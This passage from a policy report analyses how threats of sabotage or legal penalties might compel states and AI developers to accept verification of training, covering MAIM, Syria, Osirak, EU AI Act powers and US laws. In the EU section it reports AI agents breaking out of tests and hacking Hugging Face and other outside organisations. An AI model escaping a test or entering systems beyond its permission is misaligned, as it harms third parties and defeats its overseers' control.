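Speed is perhaps the most serious of these worries. David Abecassis of MIRI, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. They also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that transparency would reduce the danger.

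They are right that the problem would exist without their proposal, but it still weakens the threat. A coercer with poor information overlooks some states that refuse and suspects some that comply, which lowers p, the chance of punishment after refusal, and raises q, the chance of punishment after compliance. Suppose the coercer would detect and attack a forbidden project 60 percent of the time, and would also attack a harmless one 30 percent of the time. Giving up the forbidden project then reduces the target's risk of attack by only 30 percentage points. Inspectors could widen that gap considerably, but the threat is weakest before they arrive, when it is needed to get them admitted.

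### Whether anyone would carry it out

A nuclear power that threatens to sabotage another has to consider how the other might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American project would have to weigh that risk against the risk of American domination, and might well prefer to risk domination. American leaders could then treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

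Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research institute. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, and many will dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

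Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change. They argue that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both sides could be right about different times, since the threat may become credible only when a recursion is under way. That would be too late for a coercer who wants inspectors in place beforehand.

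Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, another group at RAND, worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too soon. They also doubt that the threat gives a determined state any reason to stop. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

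Suppose a government values its programme at 100. If the demand is to shut it down, the government loses 100 by accepting and at most 100 from sabotage, so even a very likely attack is not enough to make it yield. But if the demand is only to admit inspectors, and the government would lose only 40 by its own estimate, it should accept as long as refusal raises its chance of being attacked by more than 40 percentage points. The RAND objection is therefore strong against a ban but considerably weaker against inspection alone.

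This assumes that sabotage destroys the programme. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, because the owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and developers are learning to spread a single run over several sites. If the government would lose only 30 from an attack, it has no reason to give up 40 to avoid one, even if the attack is certain. A coercer could threaten to attack repeatedly, or to hit targets other than AI, but either makes a wider war more likely.

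In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon's cloud division said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site in Bahrain. This supports the claim that commercial data centres are exposed to physical attack. But it provides little evidence about coercion, because the strikes came in the middle of a war and Amazon's account mentions no demand for access and no attempt to stop an AI training run.

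Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a state races despite the threat of sabotage, the threat would make it spend money on protection instead of research and steer it away from the riskiest methods. That is a reasonable case for sabotage as a means of delay, but it does not help with verification, because a government protecting its data centres from attack will probably make them harder to inspect too.

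Wildeford and Delaney describe how Washington might do this on purpose. It could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its research progress. They call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination. Domestic politics would favour it. A president who opened American laboratories under a Chinese threat would be accused of giving in to blackmail, and Chinese leaders would presumably feel the same about giving in to an American threat.

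### Why fear of disaster may not restrain a race

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a simple model to show why the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, lacks this restraint.

Two states compete to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of winning, K the cost of deployment, s the chance that the system is safe, and C the harm that each state suffers if it is not. In the starkest case the loser gets no share of the prize. The two expected payoffs are then:

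Deploy first: sV − (1 − s)C − K

Wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − s)C

The catastrophe appears in both lines because an AI that escaped control would harm both states, whoever built it. It therefore cancels out, whatever its size, and deploying first is better than waiting whenever V is greater than K/s.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits keeps the peace, so waiting has a payoff of about zero. Let s now be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. Striking is better than waiting only if V is greater than (K + (1 − s)C)/s, and this threshold rises with the expected destruction.

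With s at 0.5, K at 10 and C at 1,000, a state would launch a nuclear strike only for a prize above 1,020, but it would deploy AGI for any prize above 20. For prizes between 20 and 1,020, which Tan calls the "suicide region", the state would deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you do not. It also leaves out sabotage, which MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that their proposal works by preemption, not retaliation, so the lack of a second strike does not refute it.

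To add sabotage, let m be the chance that the rival wrecks the project after the leader has spent K but before deployment. Sabotage reduces the danger to both states equally, so C still cancels, and the threshold becomes K/((1 − m)s). If sabotage succeeds half the time, the threshold only doubles, to 40. At 90 percent it reaches 200, and at about 98 percent it nears the nuclear figure. On these numbers, sabotage could restrain a race only if it were far more reliable than MAIM's critics expect.

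Tan also argues that verification would calm the race early on but could intensify it near the end. Early on, a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to work on safety. Near the end, a state that learns from inspectors that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own or, if it takes MAIM seriously, attack. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, and in the model an equal split eliminates the incentive to deploy first. This suggests that a coercer who wants inspections to last should pair the threat with an inducement.

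### Syria, 2013

Syria is the clearest recent case of a government admitting weapons inspectors to avoid an attack. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Obama, who had earlier called the use of chemical weapons a red line, prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them. On 9 September Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) arrived on 1 October, less than six weeks after the sarin attack.

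The American threat worked although it was not especially credible. Britain's parliament had voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to refuse. But the demand was specific, had deadlines, and left the Syrian government in power. Russia's sponsorship also let President Assad present his decision as a response to a friend. It is hard to separate the effect of the American threat from that of Russian pressure. Still, Syria had refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention for two decades but joined within days of the threat.

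Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. But it had not declared everything. OPCW inspectors kept finding traces of undeclared work, and the government repeatedly amended its declaration. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days later.

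Assad's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons and then cheated. The coercion still achieved something, because the declared stockpile was real and was destroyed. A state that accepted AI inspections under threat might likewise declare its well-known data centres and leave a smaller cluster undeclared.

The analogy with Syria fits a weak holdout facing a coalition much better than it fits China or the United States. Syria had no nuclear weapons and could not have stopped the strikes. It was also giving up weapons that it could hardly use without provoking an attack, whereas a government that values AI for its economy and army has more to lose.

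### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting its nuclear sites, so Israel was not trying to get inspectors in. The Israeli government attacked because it did not trust the inspectors to discover a weapons effort in time.

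This is an awkward precedent for MAIM, in which opening a site to inspection is supposed to protect it from attack. Inspectors could see what Iraq was doing with the reactor in 1981, but not what it might do later. Inspectors in a data centre would have the same problem, because chips that serve customers one month could train a new model the next.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and found that the attack on Osirak led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Defenders of the strike emphasise the delay, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

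Not every bombed programme revives in secret. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and nobody has found a replacement. But Syria cleared the site, allowed one IAEA visit and then refused to let inspectors back, so the attack did not produce lasting access either.

After an attack, a government probably could not hide its AI programme as completely as Iraq hid its nuclear programme, because very large training runs are hard to conceal. But it could spread its remaining chips over smaller sites and accept slower progress, as Iraq accepted a slower route to the bomb.

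Iraq continued to admit IAEA inspectors after 1981. They visited its declared facilities throughout the 1980s and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on the secret programme elsewhere, including in other buildings at the same nuclear complex.

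## The case for legal penalties on developers

Unlike a state, a company can't use military force to resist inspection. It also depends on governments in ways that a rival state does not, because it needs courts to enforce its contracts, legal permission to serve its customers and, in some industries, a licence to operate. A government could therefore compel an AI developer to open its training to outsiders even if it could never compel China or the United States to do so.

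### Why a company should be easier to compel

Nearly every term of the rule given earlier seems more favorable to the coercer when the target is a company. A regulator can set a deadline and see at once whether the company has missed it, which raises p, the chance of punishment after refusal. The legislature sets the size of the penalty. A company that complies can go to court if the regulator punishes it anyway, which keeps q, the chance of punishment after compliance, low without relying on the regulator's goodwill.

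A law can also reduce D, what a developer loses by accepting verification. A developer that opens its laboratory alone may lose time to competitors that stay closed. If one law binds all developers, none gains by refusing. The law can also penalize officials who leak trade secrets.

Licensing would give a government the most leverage, as it does over nuclear plants that accept resident inspectors. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a licence to train an AI model, so for now governments must rely on fines, market access and their own contracts. The United States has used such leverage before to place an outside monitor in the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE.

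### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most developed powers of this kind. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and puts heavier duties on those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models.

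The Commission's mildest power, set out in *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (Springlex, 2024), is to request the technical documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any further information needed to judge compliance.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can request access to the model, including its source code.

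The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the details of that access. Officials may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. They may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. Whether an expert counts as independent depends partly on any contracts with the provider over at least the previous twelve months. These rules allow something close to the deeper of the two kinds of audit described earlier.

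According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with the Act, or measures to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement.

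Fines back up all of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to carry out a corrective measure, or refuses access to a model.

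The procedure also includes a good deal of coercive assurance, since a company can read in advance what would end the pressure. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks those commitments or supplied false information.

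### What Brussels has used so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

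Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine, even though the title makes the letters sound optional. Providers can therefore face the full penalty for defying even the mildest power.

Several accidents then gave the AI Office more to ask about. During the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)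 notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

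The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

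In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission has publicly used only the first of its powers against these two companies, the formal demand for information. The demand produced answers where voluntary disclosure had not satisfied the Commission, a small example of companies giving information under threat of a penalty. But the answers are the companies' own accounts of themselves. Access to a model would be much stronger evidence, and the Commission has not announced a demand for it.

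The European Commission may be slow to escalate. It calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue falls short. It may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. However, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on what providers tell it.

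### Whether the Act reaches training

The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. That resembles the mild version of the demand described earlier.

But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official from the same Euronews article: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official made an exception for a model that escapes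 from a test and affects the EU market.

The two Commission statements could both be true if companies have duties during training that the Commission enforces only after the model is on sale or something has gone wrong. Inspectors could then look back at how a company trained a model, but they would have a weak legal basis for visiting during training. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use and never sell it in Europe. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

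Physical access is another gap. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview staff, but it applies to certain AI systems built on a model, not the model itself. For models, the July regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts them, which may not be the data centre where they were trained. Employee-level access might include training logs if the provider's staff reach them through the same systems. A court would probably have to decide how far that access extends.

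Some campaigners want the Commission to close this gap. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much compute a company has used. This would be training verification as this report uses the term, and the request implies that the EU can't yet do it.

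### What a fine is worth to a developer

A developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion in the preceding year could be fined at most 3 percent of that, or $1.5 billion. The cap is always at least €15 million, which matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* interprets the cap as based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025, would be about $12 billion.

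Closing the EU market would usually hurt a developer more than a fine. Assuming European customers provided 15 percent of the developer's turnover, a year's closure would cost it $7.5 billion in sales. If it saved half of that by not serving those customers, the net loss would be $3.75 billion, two and a half times the largest fine.

The developer would weigh these losses against the burden of inspection, which is probably mainly lost time. Assume a three-month lead over competitors is worth 10 percent of a year's turnover, or $5 billion. This is the least certain number in the example.

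If inspection delayed every release by three months while competitors carried on, the fine alone would not deter a developer from refusing, even if it were certain. The fine and the market closure together come to only $5.25 billion, so they would deter refusal only if it made both almost certain. If inspection delayed releases by only two weeks, the developer would lose about $0.8 billion, and the fine alone would be enough if refusing raised the chance of paying it by more than about 51 percentage points.

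The penalties therefore look adequate to enforce checks that are quick and apply to everyone, but not checks that would make a company lose its lead. They would be even less adequate to enforce a ban on further training, which would set a leading developer back by far more than three months.

Rapid growth also weakens the threat, because the cap is based on the previous year's revenue. A developer whose revenue grew from $20 billion to $50 billion in a year would face a maximum penalty of $600 million, less than the two-week delay would cost it.

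Actual fines are usually well below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. That is roughly a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's turnover, and at the same rate the $50 billion developer would pay about $125 million. Yet in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, etailment reports. The fine may not have caused the change, but the case suggests that a company may comply even when it could easily afford the fine, perhaps because it expects more fines if it doesn't. However, admitting inspectors to a laboratory would be a much larger concession than changing a results page.

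A market ban has a loophole that a fine lacks. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model with another. The Commission would then have to start again with the new model. American trade threats against EU rules make both penalties harder to use. A developer might also prefer to leave the European market.

### American state laws

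Most frontier developers are American, and their home governments have more power over them than the EU does. But federal legislation has lagged behind state legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also give the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents.

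SB 53 therefore applies to some models before release, but only through documents that the companies write. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach, requiring companies to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Coverage under both laws depends on training compute, but neither gives state inspectors a routine way to check how much compute a company has used.

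Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. This is closer to verification because someone outside the company has to do the checking. How much an audit shows about training depends on which records the auditor can see. To check the training itself, an auditor would need records such as training logs and data on the electricity and chips the company used, not just its safety framework and internal memos. A yearly audit would also mostly cover past activity and would not stop a run in progress.

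California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Rules for auditors can make their reports more trustworthy, but they help verify training only if the law also requires developers to give auditors access to training records.

The financial penalties are small. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million about every half hour. Compliance therefore depends on reputation, the prospect of lawsuits and the habit of obeying the law, which is strong in large companies with lawyers and shareholders. An executive order of December 2025 also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

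### Promises without a legal order

In September 2026 two developers offered more than any of these laws clearly required. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

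The two companies made their promises without a legal order, though pressure may have contributed. Both had recently disclosed that their models had hacked outsiders. The Commission had sent its first requests, and Regnier had mentioned recalls the day before the essay appeared. Virkkunen has also said that the AI Act already obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them, so the promises partly overlapped with an existing legal duty.

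The sequence of events fits other motives about as well. The essay appeared one day after Regnier's remark, too soon for the remark to have prompted it. The harder demands came after the essay, including the Commission's detailed questions in November and the civil investigative demands (orders to produce documents) that the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent both companies on 14 October. Anthropic moved first, but if fear of penalties were the main cause, OpenAI probably would have, since the Hugging Face attack was the more notorious incident.

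Amodei may have meant what he wrote. He also had a commercial reason to want others to follow, because admitting evaluators puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors admit them too. A company that expects regulation may also prefer to design the checks itself. I think the incidents mattered more than the investigations, because the incidents made the danger hard to deny for staff and customers as well as regulators. If so, the promises are poor evidence for coercion, though legal pressure probably made them easier to defend inside the companies.

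A promise of access also does not guarantee access. To verify training, evaluators would have to observe training runs in progress, compare the company's statements with its records, and be free to report bad findings without the company being able to remove them for it. Neither Amodei's essay nor Altman's pledge gave regulators the power to require any of this, so a statement that evaluators are welcome should carry little weight until the evaluators describe what they were allowed to see.

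The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the earlier rule, this means L is close to zero, so a company will keep to the accord only while doing so is useful or requires little sacrifice.

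Voluntary promises can acquire some force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises about privacy and security as deception. A developer that advertised outside audits and then blocked them might face a similar case. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

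The clearest recent attempt to coerce a frontier developer concerned the use of its models rather than inspection. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or he would end the contract and label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products. Officials also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The demand was specific and had a deadline, as Schelling's theory recommends, and the threat was credible.

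Amodei refused the day before the deadline. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

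On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, imposed under a different statute, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment. Anthropic kept both of its limits through the deadline, the punishment and the first round of litigation.

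This counts against the view that companies are easy to compel. The government controlled a contract, could deter other customers and carried out its threat, but Anthropic still refused. The contract was small compared with the company's other business, and giving in would have damaged its credibility with staff and customers who had chosen it because of such limits.

The courts also protected the target, which they could not do for a rival state. Judges who can stop a regulator from punishing a company that complies can also stop a government from punishing one that refuses, if the government has no proper legal basis. An inspection demand made under a statute that provides for notice, a hearing and a fixed penalty would be much harder to overturn than an order issued during a dispute.

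The refusal also doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse inspectors. The Pentagon wanted it to drop safety limits, and seven months later Anthropic volunteered to let outsiders in. How much pressure a developer will endure depends heavily on what the government asks of it, and a company that already says it wants outside checks on training may accept them more readily than most other demands. A developer that sees such checks as a threat to its lead would be harder to coerce, and neither the EU nor the US government has yet tried to force one to open a training run.

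## The case that costs will not buy acceptance

A government with no violation to hide may still refuse inspectors because it wants to keep its whole AI programme out of sight of a rival that could one day attack it. A threat of attack then gives it another reason to refuse.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this danger to explain why arms control is so rare. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies their argument to AI training. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but that access can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Even if both governments would welcome the limits, they can agree only if some amount of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

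The problem is worst when a state can't check from outside and its inspectors would have to enter buildings that house both forbidden and permitted work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, illustrate this by comparing missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else, so a rival can count silos from above. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, which Daley attributes partly to the technology. Governments also quarrelled over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and he thinks the technology made those quarrels harder to settle.

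Data centres are hard to hide, like missile silos, but they can have both civilian and military uses, like fermenters. The same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival would also learn from the answers how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

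A company has a milder version of this problem, since its inspectors are not gathering information for an air strike.

### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would require an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. They never agreed on a number, and settled that year for the partial ban mentioned earlier.

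The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so four visits a year may not have decided the matter. Domestic politics made compromise harder. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and nobody knew how practical this was. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a ban could assume the easiest conditions for cheating and reject the ban if any chance of cheating remained. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same by asking about ever smaller training runs, or runs divided among several firms. Each question would increase the access a government had to demand.

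Neither superpower was coercing the other in these talks. A coercer hopes to make the target tolerate more inspections, and the rule given earlier suggests when it can. Suppose a government loses 20 by accepting a limit on training, and another 5 for each yearly inspection because of what the inspectors learn. It would lose 120 if punished, and accepting lowers the chance of punishment from 0.6 to 0.1. The threat is then worth 0.5 × 120 = 60. Seven inspections bring D, the government's total loss from accepting, to 55. Since this is less than 60, the government accepts all seven.

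Suppose inspectors also learn where an attack would hurt most, so that each yearly inspection adds 0.05 to the chance of punishment after acceptance. The same threat now secures only three inspections. To get seven, the coercer would have to threaten a loss of more than 366. At ten inspections, accepting is as likely to bring punishment as refusing, so no threat works.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a bigger threat is less effective against a state or developer that fears exposure than against one that fears losing profits or its lead.

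For AI, the strength of this argument depends on how much inspectors would reveal that rivals don't already know. Satellites can find large data centres, so a visit would reveal less about where to attack than a visit to a hidden missile would, but it would reveal much more about what goes on inside. The argument therefore seems stronger for military sites, and for laboratories whose methods a rival could copy, than for ordinary commercial data centres.

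### Narrower checks

The usual reply is that better technology could reassure a rival while revealing less. Checks would need what Daley calls "filterability", the ability to separate the answer to one question, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, from everything else an inspector could learn. The inspected government could also confirm what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of extra information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

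Checks built into chips would make many inspection visits unnecessary, but governments would have to trust whoever builds the chips. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second processor attached to each AI chip that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done. A government would worry that a rival had planted a secret weakness in the design. People have long had similar fears about two American encryption standards, which they suspect the US National Security Agency of weakening.

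Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply one of these processors. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. Each bloc could then trust the chip without trusting the other bloc's half. The blocs would still need a tamper-proof casing that both trusted, perhaps one casing inside another, each made by a different bloc. They could also design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other.

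These designs could lower D a good deal. But they require the target's engineers to help build the system before anyone uses it, and a coercer can hardly threaten a country into sincere joint research. If the coercer designed the chips alone and made the target buy them, it would save time, but the target would again have the suspicions that joint design was meant to remove.

Daley also warns that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when a rival compares them with power use, hiring and satellite images. The inspected state must also worry about what future AI could extract from data its rival has stored. It therefore offers less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and its rival's politicians respond by demanding more access. This cycle is plausible, but its strength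 is unknown because no rival states have yet run an AI verification scheme.

### Whether pressure looks like containment

A target may also refuse because it thinks verification is a pretext for holding it back. Pressure can strengthen that belief, especially when the coercer already restricts the target's technology for its own advantage.

American officials often describe China's attitude this way. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had seemed serious in 2023 about an emergency channel for AI. But four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks, which McGuire cites, told the paper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and then turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

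Chinese statements support part of this account. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to Washington's November rule on renting advanced chips. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called for the United States to address "the negative factors it has introduced", as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. (Global Times is a state-run newspaper.)

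These complaints are about chips and supply chains, not inspections. It is natural to infer that Beijing would also see inspectors as part of a containment policy, but that goes beyond the complaints themselves. American officials have given Beijing some reason to see inspectors that way. After Trump and Xi's November meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

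Sullivan also gave the Los Angeles Times a simpler explanation for what happened in Geneva, which was that China cared less than the United States about artificial general intelligence and so found talk of losing control rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is so indifferent. He thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

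A coercer's best approach depends on which explanation is right. If Beijing suspects a trap, new sanctions will deepen the suspicion, and an assurance about when they would end might help. If Beijing merely thinks the danger is remote, a frightening accident could persuade it more than sanctions would. The paper reports that the two governments discussed an emergency channel again in 2026 because both were alarmed by Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic.

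### What the 2026 talks agreed

China's commerce ministry says China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. McGuire's recommendation to keep AI safety separate from export controls would be hard to follow because the same two men also negotiate over trade.

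At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that they left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose. Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

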